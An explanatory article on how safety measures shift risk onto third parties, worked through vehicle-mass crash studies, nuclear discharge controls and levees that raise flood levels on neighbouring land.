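# How safety measures can shift risk onto other people

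## What it means for a safety measure to harm others

A safety measure is anything people do to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as wearing a helmet, getting a vaccine, fitting a lock or setting rules for how to build a power station. Such measures take money and effort, which the people who adopt them usually weigh against the protection they get. Sometimes a measure also harms other people. A heavy car protects the people inside it but hits other cars harder, and a levee that keeps a river out of one town can raise the water in the next. Economists, lawyers, engineers and scholars of war have all studied cases like these, but they mostly use different terms, so a few need defining first.

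Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over everyone who might be affected. If each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 500 chance of dying from a hazard this year, the expected harm is two deaths, though the actual number may be none or five.

An externality is a good or bad effect of a decision on someone who took no part in it. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* (Lee, 2022), for example, applies the term to both the benefits and the harms that technologies such as autonomous vehicles bring to outsiders. A harmful effect is a negative externality. Here, a third party is anyone affected by a safety measure who neither chose it nor was meant to benefit from it. A risk transfer occurs when a measure lowers one party's expected harm and raises another's. Displacement is narrower and means that a threat moves from a protected target to an unprotected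 one, as when a burglar sees an alarm and tries the house next door.

### Counting the harm on both sides

Suppose a safety measure reduces expected harm to the people it protects by b and raises expected harm to everyone else by e, both compared with what would happen without the measure. Total expected harm then changes by e − b. The external-to-internal ratio, e/b, is the harm added for others per unit of harm removed for the people protected.

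Take a workshop with 20 workers and bad air (the figures are invented). Each worker has a 50% chance of lung disease over a decade, so the expected harm is 10 cases. Cleaner air would bring each worker's chance down to 20%, or 4 cases in all, which makes b equal to 6. The owner can clean the air in different ways:

- A filter traps the fumes, including those that used to leak out of the windows. For each of 200 people living on the street, the chance of disease falls by one percentage point. That is 2 cases fewer, so e is −2.
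- A fan blows the fumes onto the street, and each resident's chance rises by one percentage point. Now e is 2.
- The same fan points at a school yard with 300 pupils, whose chances each rise by three percentage points. Now e is 9.

| Measure | b | e | Change in total harm (e − b) | Ratio (e/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 6 | −2 | −8 | −1/3 |
| Fan, onto the street | 6 | 2 | −4 | 1/3 |
| Fan, into the school yard | 6 | 9 | +3 | 1.5 |

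The filter has a positive spillover because it also protects people who never paid for it. Pointing the fan at the school does more harm than it prevents, so it is wrong by almost any standard. Pointing it at the street is harder to judge, because four fewer people fall ill overall, but the residents are worse off than before and were not consulted. At any ratio between 0 and 1, total harm falls but other people are made worse off. At exactly 1, the measure moves harm without reducing the total.

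The ratio doesn't show the size of a measure's effects, so a trivial measure and an enormous one can have the same ratio. Gains and losses among third parties can also cancel, because e is a sum over all of them. If the owner turned a fan from the east side of the building to the west, e might be zero even though the western neighbours were worse off.

### Swapping a risk and shifting it

Many complaints that a safety measure "creates new risks" are about risks to the people it protects, not to third parties. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985), an essay in the magazine *Regulation*, separates cases where a person exchanges one danger for another from cases where the risk shifts to someone else. The first group includes the United States' decision to ban the sweetener cyclamate and keep saccharin, although high-dose animal tests seemed to show more danger from saccharin; Canada did the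 reverse. It also includes American regulators' requirement that manufacturers treat children's pyjamas with TRIS, a fire retardant. About five years later, people became concerned that absorbing TRIS through the skin could cause cancer.

One such case is a proposed recall of General Motors cars for a faulty axle part. The economist Lester Lave calculated that, over the car's remaining life, the part's failure posed less than a tenth of the risk of driving a few miles. An owner who drove to the dealer for the inspection would have faced more risk on the way than the inspection could remove.

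In the accounting above, such a swap changes b but not e. It can cancel the protection or make it negative, as with the axle, but it gives no one else grounds for complaint. Whipple calls both swaps and shifts between people "risk transfers". The narrower sense, which covers only shifts between people, is more useful here because they raise the question of what one person may do to another, whereas a regulator can fix a bad swap by choosing a better measure for the same person.

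His main example of a shift comes from French nuclear power. In 1981 Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani compared nine systems for controlling the liquid and gaseous discharges of reactors in normal operation, six of them in use in France. The systems reduced the public's radiation dose but exposed the workers who installed or monitored them. In eight of the nine, the workers' added dose was larger than the public's reduction, and in two it was 400 times as large. If harm is proportional to dose, those eight systems had a ratio above 1.

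The ratio of 400 may be less damning than it sounds, because it can come from a very small reduction for the public as easily as from a large dose to the workers. It is also doubtful whether the workers count as third parties. They did not choose the control system and it was not there to protect them, but they took a paid job and could know something of its dangers. Whipple saw nothing inherently wrong in such measures, because workers and the public face risk under different conditions of information, consent and pay. He left it as a political question whether the values behind such a choice are the right ones. His point was that these risks to workers exist and are likely to arise whenever someone tries to make things safer.

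A more general version of the argument uses the cost of the safety measure. In 1979, Stuart Black and Friedrich Niehaus, working on a joint project of two international research bodies, estimated from West German data that making and installing about $33 million worth of safety equipment causes the equivalent of one worker's death. A measure that costs $11 million for each life it saves would then have a ratio of one third, and one that costs $66 million a ratio of 2. Above $33 million per life saved, a measure would cause more deaths than it prevents. This threshold is probably too low, because the same workers would otherwise have been making something else and having accidents there, and only the additional deaths should count toward e.

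Whipple adds a more diffuse harm. Money spent on safety does not go into incomes, and richer people live longer. Samuel Preston had attributed about 16% of the world's gain in life expectancy between 1938 and 1963 to rising incomes. Whipple applied that share to the American gain of 2.8 years between 1970 and 1983 and estimated that rising incomes had added a little under half a year of life, or roughly 50,000 fewer deaths annually. He stressed that this was imprecise, and it does apply a worldwide estimate to a single country in a later period. The example shows that e can be spread so thinly over a population that nobody could identify a victim.

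A safety measure can kill identifiable people without transferring risk to others. Suppose, as Whipple does, that a vaccine saves a hundred lives and causes two deaths. If everyone who takes it runs the same risks, each of them is better off in expectation. The two deaths are then subtracted from the benefit, so b is 98 and e, the harm to others, is zero. Afterwards the deaths can look like a transfer, because the two who died may not have been among the hundred whom the disease would have killed. Had the two deaths fallen on people outside the programme, b would be 100 and e would be 2. The net saving is 98 lives in both cases, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the vaccine replaced one risk with another for the same people or shifted risk onto others.

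Whipple recommends that regulators consider the total, or "net risk". He concedes that nobody knows how common bad cases are, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. He selected his cases to show that the problem exists.

### "Offensive externalities" and the order of inventions

"Offensive externalities" is a rare name for this kind of harm. It appears in *Thinking Out Loud*, a thread about safety technologies (last activity listed as October 4, 2024) on the forum of the research community Summer of Protocols. The thread's examples are SUVs, which displace risk onto smaller cars, and flood barriers, which increase erosion on neighbouring land. "Offensive" here means harmful to others, but writers on security use the word for attack. For example, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial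 Intelligence*, reserve it for AI systems that people design or use to conduct attacks, exploit vulnerabilities or disrupt societies. The established terms "negative externality", "risk transfer" and "displacement" avoid this confusion.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that inventions do less damage if protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. The paper argues that governments and funders should therefore speed up protective technologies and delay or halt dangerous ones. Low-emission energy is the existing precedent. To illustrate why the order matters, Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, imagines in his own chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, sparing the New World its great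 epidemics.

In their announcement of the preprint, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out the categories. Risk-increasing technologies have negative effects on society, either through insidious harm or because they could cause a catastrophe. The protective ones come in three types, for which Sandberg supplies the examples:

- Safety technologies reduce or prevent the negative effects by modifying the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power station that burns fossil fuel.
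- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it was. Sandberg puts seat belts and airbags here.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk, as clean energy does.

All of these definitions measure harm to society as a whole. The forum thread's doubt has force for that reason, although its examples fit the categories badly: a flood barrier guards against a river, and the extra weight of an SUV doesn't make cars in general less dangerous. Sandbrink and colleagues could fairly answer that a product which adds more harm than it removes is not a safety technology in their sense. That would exclude the fan that blows into the school yard, but not the fan that blows onto the street, which meets the definition because it lowers total harm, even though it leaves the residents worse off.

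The proposal became more modest over time. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) offered a "responsible innovation principle". The December 2023 revision described a way to reduce "a specific risk across a technology portfolio". It presented this as one lens among others, whose suggestions would then need wider scrutiny. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also renamed the idea. During the wider scrutiny, someone would have to ask who loses. Sandberg comes close to asking this earlier. His conditions that favour the approach include that a protective technology should act directly on the problem, since very indirect effects are hard to judge, and that people must be able to make the protective technology itself safe.

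*Thinking Out Loud* raises further worries in quick remarks without data. One is that the weapons of the First World War favoured the defender, and trenches and machine guns made the war long and bloody. Another is that access to protection is unequal, so a country with good defences might pursue riskier development than it would if it were exposed to the consequences, and leave others to bear them. *Thinking Out Loud* still considers it sensible to shorten the gap between a dangerous technology and its remedy. Research meant to make AI safe raises the same question of who carries the remaining risk.

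### How harm gets from one party to another

Making and installing safety equipment can hurt people, as the French reactors show. Once a measure is in place, it can harm third parties in four main ways. Physical deflection is the only one that doesn't depend on other people changing their behavior.

- **Physical deflection:** the measure redirects water, fumes or the force of a collision, and someone else stands in the new path.
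- **Diversion of an attacker:** a thief or other adversary finds one target too hard and picks a softer one, which is displacement in the strict sense.
- **Changed behaviour:** people who feel better protected take more risk, a response known as risk compensation, and others share the consequences.
- **A rival's response:** one state arms for its own security, its neighbours feel less secure and arm in turn, and the result is what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

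## How heavier vehicles protect their occupants at others' expense

A collision between two vehicles is a simple case of physical deflection. The heavier vehicle's weight makes the crash gentler for its occupants and harsher for the people in the other vehicle. Researchers' figures for the external-to-internal ratio range from less than 0.1 to about 7, and much of that variation depends on the vehicle's initial weight.

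### What happens in a head-on crash

Sudden changes of speed injure people, and crash researchers write such a change as Δv ("delta-v"). Suppose two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet head-on at speeds v₁ and v₂ and lock together. Their combined momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same through the crash:

m₁v₁ − m₂v₂ = (m₁ + m₂)V

Here V is the velocity of the wreck just after impact. The first vehicle's speed changes by v₁ − V and the second's by v₂ + V, so:

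Δv₁ = (v₁ + v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Δv₂ = (v₁ + v₂) × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

The closing speed is v₁ + v₂. Each vehicle's speed changes by a share of this in proportion to the other's mass, so a vehicle twice as heavy as the other changes speed by half as much.

When a 3,000 kg pickup and a 1,500 kg car collide at a closing speed of 100 km/h, the pickup's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 67 km/h. If both vehicles had been 1,500 kg cars or both had been 3,000 kg pickups, each vehicle's speed would have changed by 50 km/h. Extra mass in itself therefore doesn't help the occupants of either vehicle when both vehicles have it.

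The two changes always add up to 100 km/h. If the risk of death rose in proportion to Δv, the pickup would add exactly as much risk for the other driver as it removed for its own. But the risk rises much faster than that. If it grows as the 3.5th power of Δv, and each driver's risk in the crash between equal cars is set at 1, the pickup driver's risk is 0.24 and the car driver's is 2.74. The total is 2.98 instead of 2, or about 49% more. The pickup lowers its own driver's risk by 0.76 and raises the other driver's by 1.74, which is 2.3 units added for each unit removed. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it leaves out the size and structure of the vehicles and every crash that isn't head-on.

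The exponent is realistic, though. Evans's (2004) book chapter *Vehicle mass and size* draws on American records of fatal crashes and includes analyses he made with M. C. Frick. In head-on crashes between cars with unbelted drivers, the ratio of driver deaths in the lighter cars to those in the heavier ones was close to the ratio of the heavier car's mass to the lighter car's, raised to the power 3.58. The chapter's examples for various kinds of two-car crash give exponents from 3.45 to 3.80. A separate comparison of death risk with Δv gave 3.54, although Evans considers such close agreement partly luck, since the calculation ignores so many details.

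With an exponent of 3.58, the driver of a car half as heavy as the other is 12 times as likely to die as the other driver. When Evans wrote, the masses differed that much in only about 1% of American two-car crashes, but they differed by more than 20% in half of such crashes. A 20% difference makes the driver of the lighter car almost twice as likely to die.

This method compares deaths on the two sides of the same crashes, so it is largely unaffected by differences in who buys which cars. If drivers of heavy cars tend to speed, more people die in both vehicles and the ratio of deaths hardly changes. But the ratio can't show which side's risk changed. Evans imagines a new car that cuts its own driver's risk by 15% and the other driver's by 5%. If it collides with an old car, the old car's driver is 12% more likely to die than the new car's driver, even though both are safer than before.

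### Separating mass from size

Heavy cars are usually large as well, and although greater mass increases the danger to the other driver, greater size reduces it. A longer car has more metal to crush, which spreads the change of speed over more time and reduces the force on both drivers. Evans compares this to putting a stiff mattress between the cars just before they hit.

A passenger makes a car heavier without making it bigger, so Evans (2001), in *Causal influence of car mass and size on driver fatality risk*, used passengers to isolate the effect of mass. He analysed 3,118 head-on crashes from 1975 to 1998 in which one driver had a front passenger, the other was alone, and at least one driver died. He included only crashes in which nobody wore a seat belt, because there were too few with belted occupants to analyse. When the cars had equal mass, not counting occupants, the passenger's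 presence lowered the ratio of the accompanied driver's risk of death to the lone driver's by 14.5%.

The 14.5% figure is again a ratio, and it comes from observation. To divide it between the drivers, Evans built an equation that combines the effect of unequal masses with the finding that crashes between equal cars are less deadly when both cars are heavier, and therefore larger. By this calculation, the passenger lowers the driver's own risk by 7.5% and raises the other driver's by 8.1%, so total risk rises by 0.3% and the external-to-internal ratio is about 1.08.

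The equation gives a more favorable result when a driver replaces a car with a heavier, correspondingly larger one. If one of two 1,400 kg cars becomes a 1,475 kg car, its driver's risk falls by about 11%, the other driver's rises by about 7%, and the total falls by 2.2%. The ratio of added to removed risk is around 0.6, which makes this the same kind of case as the fan that blows fumes onto the street. Total risk in a crash with a 1,400 kg car is lowest when the replacement weighs about 1,670 kg. Beyond about 2,015 kg, it is higher than it was between the two original cars.

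### Counting the deaths on each side

Evans's equation covers crashes between cars, but much of the concern in the United States has been about light trucks, which usually include pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, White (2002) used a national sample of crashes that police recorded between 1995 and 1999 to estimate how the chance of a death in each type of vehicle depended on the type of vehicle it hit. Her model accounted for the weather, the road, speeding, negligent driving, the drivers' ages and other circumstances. She ran a parallel analysis for pedestrians and cyclists.

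White then calculated what would happen if cars replaced all the light trucks on American roads, a category that in her data included pickups and vans but not SUVs. Each year there would be 3,695 fewer fatal crashes among people outside the trucks, 60% of them crashes that killed pedestrians or cyclists. The trucks' former occupants would be less protected and have 1,435 more fatal crashes. By this estimate, light trucks caused 2.6 fatal crashes for others for each one they prevented for their occupants. For SUVs the ratio was only 0.44, which would mean that they prevented more than twice as many fatal crashes for their occupants as they caused for others.

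The published article, White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), gives a ratio of at least 4.3 for large vehicles. Some of the difference from the working paper's ratio comes from the data. The article adds motorcyclists to the victims, and its crashes run to 2001, according to Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*. A likely error in the working paper may explain more of the difference. To turn the extra risk for former truck occupants into a number of crashes, White multiplies it by 4,542,000 crashes a year, but a footnote in the same paper puts the number of crashes involving light trucks at 2,092,000. Using the footnote's figure cuts the estimated protection that trucks give their occupants by more than half and raises the ratio to nearly 6. The same correction raises the ratio for SUVs from 0.44 to about 3.5.

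This is an inference from the printed numbers, and White may also have revised other parts of the method. Still, it suggests that the low figure for SUVs is unreliable. That figure was uncertain anyway, because the sample included only 16 crashes in which SUV occupants died. White's work supports a ratio well above 1 for light trucks in the 1990s, but not a precise value.

Vehicle type is only a rough measure of weight. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) used vehicle identification numbers to look up the weights of 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions recorded by police in eight states. They estimated how the chance of a death in one vehicle depended on the weights of both. When the other vehicle was 1,000 lb (about 450 kg) heavier, the chance of a death rose by 47%. The absolute increase was small, about 0.11 percentage points, because few collisions kill anyone.

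Anderson and Auffhammer also estimated how much weight protects a vehicle's own occupants. After adjusting for the drivers' age and sex and for seat belts, they found that an extra 1,000 lb in a person's own vehicle lowered the chance of a death there by about 0.10 percentage points, roughly as much as it raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle. This ratio near 1 agrees with what Evans found for passengers, but it applies only to weight. Being hit by a light truck raised the chance of death by 40% compared with being hit by a car of the same weight. Anderson and Auffhammer suggest stiff frames and mismatched heights as causes, though they can't rule out that truck owners drive more aggressively.

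The effect seems smaller in newer vehicles. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) used a similar method to study Texas crashes involving vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019. They estimated that an extra 1,000 lb in the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 31%. They think safer vehicles may partly explain why the effect is smaller than in the earlier work, where the average model year was 1992.

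Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 of accident costs on others over its lifetime, in 2006 dollars. As he describes in Resources' *Vehicular Brinksmanship*, he combined crash risks for cars and light trucks with a model of what buyers want, based on sales from 1999 to 2006, to calculate how buyers would respond to a tax equal to that cost. In 2006 such a tax would have reduced sales of new light trucks by about 12% and prevented the equivalent of 204 deaths, or about 0.5% of the national total, counting 20 disabling injuries as one death. White's figures are much larger, partly because she considered replacing every light truck on the road, whereas Li's tax would affect only new sales.

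### When more weight stops helping

All these estimates give the average effect of an extra pound, but the effect depends on how much the vehicle already weighs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit founded by American insurance associations, measured this in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), which compares vehicles below and above its sample's average weight of 4,000 lb (about 1,800 kg). The figures below are changes in driver deaths per million registered vehicles per year when a vehicle gains 500 lb.

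| Vehicle that gains 500 lb | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths of drivers in cars it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 lb | 17 fewer | less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 lb | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 lb | less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 lb | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 lb | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 lb | less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

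The ratio of harm to others over protection gained is below 0.06 for a light car, so a buyer who moves from a very small car to a medium one gains a lot of protection and does almost no harm to other drivers. For a heavy pickup, the ratio is at least 7. Heavier-than-average cars and SUVs have no meaningful ratio, because their own drivers gained nothing from the added weight. Light pickups fit the pattern poorly, but they are rare, since 97% of late-model pickups weighed more than 4,000 lb in the most recent period.

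IIHS gives two reasons why the benefit of extra weight runs out. A heavy vehicle already outweighs most of the vehicles it is likely to hit, and better airbags and other equipment have left less risk for extra weight to remove. The head-on example illustrates the first reason. If the 3,000 kg pickup gains another 500 kg, its own change of speed drops from 33 to 30 km/h, and the 1,500 kg car's rises from 67 to 70 km/h. If risk rises with the 3.5th power of the change of speed, the pickup driver's risk falls by only 0.07 units while the car driver's rises by 0.51, a ratio of nearly 7. The close match with the pickup data is a coincidence, but the car driver's risk rises by more than the pickup driver's falls because the pickup driver already faced little risk.

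Official crash ratings don't show how a vehicle's weight affects the risk to its occupants or to other people. In a frontal test the vehicle hits a fixed barrier, which simulates a crash with a vehicle of the same weight, so buyers can only use the results to compare vehicles of similar size. Duong and Scott argue that this omission may be useful, because ratings that included weight would encourage people to buy heavier vehicles, even though they would describe the buyer's own risk more accurately.

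### Who drives the heavy vehicles

IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) gives more recent figures, for 2023 models and earlier versions with the same design. It covers driver deaths from 2021 to 2024, both in each class of vehicle and in other vehicles that crashed with that class. The rates are again per million registered vehicles per year.

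| Class | Own drivers | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Minicars | 158 | 55 |
| Small cars | 79 | 56 |
| Large cars | 104 | 107 |
| Midsize SUVs | 24 | 46 |
| Very large SUVs | 20 | 70 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 |
| All vehicles | 37 | 53 |

In crashes involving very large pickups, more than four drivers of other vehicles die for every pickup driver. These pickups are no safer for their own drivers than midsize SUVs and are more than twice as deadly to other drivers, which is consistent with the finding that extra weight eventually stops protecting a vehicle's own occupants. But weight can't explain all the differences in the table. Large cars have higher death rates than very large SUVs, both for their own drivers and for drivers of other vehicles, although they are not heavier. Some of the worst large cars are muscle cars such as the Dodge Charger, and IIHS attributes their record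 mainly to how people drive them.

The two-wheel-drive version of the Volkswagen Atlas, a midsize SUV, has an other-driver death rate of 94, while the four-wheel-drive version has a rate of 13. Four-wheel drive can't explain a sevenfold difference. Most of it must come from chance, since deaths involving any one model are few, and from who drives the two versions and where. IIHS adjusts the rates for drivers' age and sex, but not for speed or miles driven. Similarly, Evans found that two-door cars had a 44% higher rate of involvement in fatal crashes than four-door cars over the same distance, though the number of doors itself has little effect on how dangerous a car is.

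The age of the other vehicle also affects these rates. All the models in the 2026 table are recent, but many of the vehicles they hit were older and protected their occupants less well. This probably explains why the average rate is higher for other drivers (53) than for the models' own drivers (37). Some of the apparent harm from a new pickup is therefore due to the age of the vehicle it hits, and would occur with any new vehicle.

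The 2025 figures avoid this second problem because the study behind them, Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, used only crashes in which both vehicles were one to four years old. They don't fully avoid the first, since a death rate per registered vehicle still depends on how often and how fast people drive it.

Anderson and Auffhammer dealt with driver behaviour most thoroughly. Because they examined only collisions that had already happened, differences in how often people crash couldn't produce their result. Reckless owners of heavy vehicles might still have had more violent collisions, so they ran three further tests:

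- They looked at collisions between vehicles of equal weight. If heavy vehicles attracted drivers who have worse crashes, these collisions should have been deadlier when both vehicles were heavy, but they were not.
- They compared vehicles of the same make and model, and the effect of weight remained.
- They used the number of people in the striking vehicle as a source of extra weight, much as Evans had done, and got a similar estimate.

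The effect of weight on people in the other vehicle is well supported, but how often heavy vehicles crash is less certain. Anderson and Auffhammer cite estimates that light trucks have 13% to 45% more collisions with other vehicles than cars do. Li reports a study by T. Gayer in which the higher crash rate cancelled the safety advantage that light trucks gave their own drivers. Light trucks could crash more because they take longer to brake, because of the kind of people who buy them, or because drivers take more risk when they feel protected. If the vehicles themselves cause some of the extra collisions, studies that look only at what happens once vehicles collide understate the harm to others.

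### How much of the harm was a design choice

Manufacturers can argue that much of this harm had little to do with weight. Cars have structures at the front that absorb energy by crumpling. On older SUVs and pickups these structures sat higher, so in a crash they missed the car's structures and rode up over its hood. From 2009, manufacturers lined up the front ends of SUVs and pickups with those of cars, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped negotiate.

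The danger to people in cars then fell sharply. In 2011–2016, car occupants were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 lb than in a crash with another car. In 2017–2022, they were 20% more likely to die. Pickups improved less, from 2.5 times as deadly as cars to 1.9 times. The earlier sample already included many vehicles with the new design, so the original gap may have been larger.

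The redesign doesn't account for all of the improvement. Over the same years, manufacturers strengthened car bodies and fitted more side airbags, which would have saved some car occupants whatever hit them. Cars also became slightly heavier on average, and the share of new SUVs above 5,000 lb fell from nearly 11% to 7.4%. Still, IIHS attributes most of the improvement to the design changes. Most of the extra danger that heavy SUVs posed compared with cars disappeared, even though they remained heavy.

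By contrast, an earlier study, *Updated Evaluation of Size and Mass Effects in Front-to-Front Crashes* (2009), found that weight mattered much more than any other vehicle characteristic, including front-end stiffness, in head-on crashes from 1981 to 2006. However, stiffness is not the same as alignment, and all the vehicles in that study were built before the redesign. Evans cites figures that allow a larger role for design. In frontal crashes between cars and SUVs, five car drivers died for every SUV driver. Weight accounted for most of that gap, but after adjusting for weight, the car driver was still about twice as likely to die.

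The risk to car occupants came partly from poor alignment between vehicles and partly from differences in mass. Better alignment removed a large part of the harm, and these figures show no sign that it made SUV occupants less safe. The risk from mass is harder to remove because, when two vehicles collide, conservation of momentum means the lighter one changes speed more. Mass now accounts for a greater share of the danger that SUVs and pickups pose. Even this risk may be partly avoidable, since Monfort's results suggest that vehicles above 4,000 lb could lose weight with little loss of protection for their occupants.

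### People on foot

A car's weight matters much less to a pedestrian than to people in another vehicle, because a 75 kg person is too light to slow any car much. Evans calculates that a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h changes speed by 46.2 km/h if the car weighs 900 kg and by 48.0 km/h if it weighs 1,800 kg. He estimates that the heavier car makes death roughly 15% more likely, but only as an order of magnitude, because the relationship behind the estimate comes from people inside vehicles.

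The shape of the front is more important. A low front hits an adult in the legs and tends to throw them onto the hood, while a high one hits the chest or head and is more likely to push the person underneath. Tyndall studied 3,375 American crashes from 2016 to 2021 that each involved one vehicle and one pedestrian. After he allowed for speed and other circumstances, a front end 10 cm higher was associated with a 22% higher risk that the pedestrian would die.

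His sample overrepresents pedestrian deaths. He started with 13,783 crashes but had to drop most of them because the records lacked the speed, the model or some other detail. Pedestrians died in 9.1% of the crashes he kept, compared with 6.7% of the original set, perhaps because police officers fill in the forms more carefully after a death.

From these results, Tyndall estimates that limiting front-end height to 1.25 m would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year in the United States, about 7% of the 7,400 in 2021. Annual deaths had risen by about 3,100 since 2010, so taller vehicles can explain some of the increase, but most of it must have other causes. Unlike car drivers, pedestrians also can't respond to the danger by buying a heavier vehicle themselves.

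A high front end is mostly a matter of style and use, and lowering it need not reduce the occupants' protection much. Other features force a trade-off between the safety of occupants and that of people outside. Thicker pillars on either side of the windscreen support the roof better when a car rolls over, but they also block more of the driver's view. Suppose a pillar is 12 cm wide and stands 60 cm from the driver, whose eyes are 6.5 cm apart. At a distance of 10 m, it hides a strip about 1 m wide from both eyes. Making the pillar a quarter wider, at 15 cm, widens the strip by half, to about 1.5 m. When a driver turns across a pedestrian's path, the hidden strip moves across the crossing, and a pedestrian walking at a matching speed can stay within it for much of the turn.

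A long hood has a similar drawback. It gives the vehicle more length to crush, which helps its occupants and, by Evans's reasoning, the people in the other vehicle too. But it also hides more of the road from the driver, which would endanger people just in front of the vehicle. If a driver's eyes are 1.5 m above the road and the hood's front edge is 2 m ahead of them and 1.1 m high, the driver can't see the road surface for the first 5.5 m in front of the vehicle. Another half metre of hood at the same height increases that distance to nearly 7 m.

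Tyndall's estimate of 509 deaths doesn't include the danger from blind zones. He estimated how likely a pedestrian is to die once a vehicle has hit them, whereas a blind zone makes the driver more likely to hit them.

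## Flood defences that raise the water elsewhere

A levee is a long bank, usually of earth, that keeps a flooding river off low-lying land. Like a heavy vehicle, it protects some people by deflecting harm onto others, but those it harms can be much further away. A levee can raise the water on the opposite bank, in towns upstream or further down the valley, and a sea wall can do the same on the far side of a bay. The Show-Me Institute, a think tank in Missouri, quotes a 1995 statement by the federal government's audit office that there was little disagreement that levees increase flood levels. It is harder to settle how large the increase is and whether the protection justifies it.

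### How a levee raises a river

When a river without levees floods, it spreads over its floodplain, the flat land on either side. Some of the water keeps moving slowly downstream, and some stands in the fields until the river drops. A levee removes both the extra width for the flow and the space for storing water.

The lost width makes the river deeper alongside the levee, because the same amount of water has to get through a narrower gap each second. Engineers estimate the depth with Manning's equation, which for wide, steady flow is roughly:

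Q = W × h^(5/3) × √S / n

Here Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, W is the width of the water in metres, h is its depth in metres, S is the slope and n is the roughness of the ground. If flow, slope and roughness stay the same, depth is proportional to 1/W to the power 0.6. As an invented example, suppose a flood fills a valley 1,000 m wide to a depth of 5 m. A levee that closes off 200 m of that width raises the water to about 5.7 m, so people on the opposite bank face an extra 70 cm. The real effect would usually be smaller, because water on a floodplain is shallower and slower than water in the channel, so closing off part of the floodplain removes less capacity than this calculation assumes.

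The deeper water also slows the river upstream and raises its level, as a partial dam would. This "backwater" fades with distance, but where the river falls by only 10 cm per kilometre, a rise of 70 cm can still be noticeable ten kilometres or more upstream.

Further downstream, the lost storage matters most. A floodplain fills while the river is rising and empties while it is falling, which lowers the flood's peak and spreads the water over a longer time. Croghan (2013), in *Economic Model for Optimal Flood Risk Transfer*, explains that high levees on both banks send the water through faster and with less of this flattening, which causes higher peaks for people downstream. Two metres of water over the 459 km² behind the Sny Island levees in Illinois, for example, would be about 920 million cubic metres, or just over a day's flow in a river carrying 10,000 cubic metres per second.

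The rise is small when the levee stands far back from the channel, or when the land behind it is so high that little of it would have flooded without the levee. Storage also matters less in a flood that lasts for weeks, because an open floodplain would already be full when the peak arrived. If the river overtops the levee, the land behind it still fills and stores water.

However, engineers can predict a small effect and be wrong. The US Army Corps of Engineers predicted that a levee around Valley Park, near St. Louis, would add only a few inches of flooding in nearby areas. *Flood Thy Neighbor*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, reports that the Corps relied on outdated models and never measured the actual effect after building the levee. Nearby towns flooded repeatedly while Valley Park stayed dry, and residents of those towns blamed the levee. Without measurements,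 it is hard to tell how much of the water was due to the levee.

### Water levels around the Sny Island levees

The Sny Island levees run 54 miles along the Illinois side of the Mississippi and protect mostly farmland. In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (2016), Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how the river would behave without them. The model has one component for flow along the channel and another for water spreading over the floodplain, as the team described in a 2014 conference abstract, *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts*.

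The researchers simulated floods of several sizes. The smallest was one that the river reaches every two years on average, and others were the 5-year flood and the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. The largest was a 500-year flood according to the abstract, but a 400-year flood according to *Behind the Levee*, a summary from UC Davis, the lead author's university. For each size, they compared the river with and without the Sny levees. They also ran simulations in which the levees could fail, using an assumed probability of failure.

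In a model of the 100-year flood, the levees raised the river by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 m and by as much as 2.4 m in places. One of those places was Hannibal, Missouri, where UC Davis puts the added water at up to 8 feet (2.4 m). Nobody can observe the same flood with and without the levees, so the increase has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how easily water crosses the open floodplain in the model.

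The researchers then estimated the damage to crops and to each building, and calculated that the levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, most of it to farming. But up to 31% of the homes and up to 22% of the commercial buildings behind the levees face more expected damage than they would without them. These buildings stand on higher ground at the landward edge of the floodplain, where floods seldom reached before. The river now runs higher, so when a levee fails or overflows, the water can come in at a higher level than it used to.

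The added damage to these and some agricultural buildings comes to $562,500 a year, or about 1% of the damage prevented. Their owners aren't third parties, since the levees are meant to protect them. The figures exclude losses to third parties, who are people in places such as Hannibal. The study therefore shows that the levees send a lot of water to other people, but it doesn't give an external-to-internal ratio.

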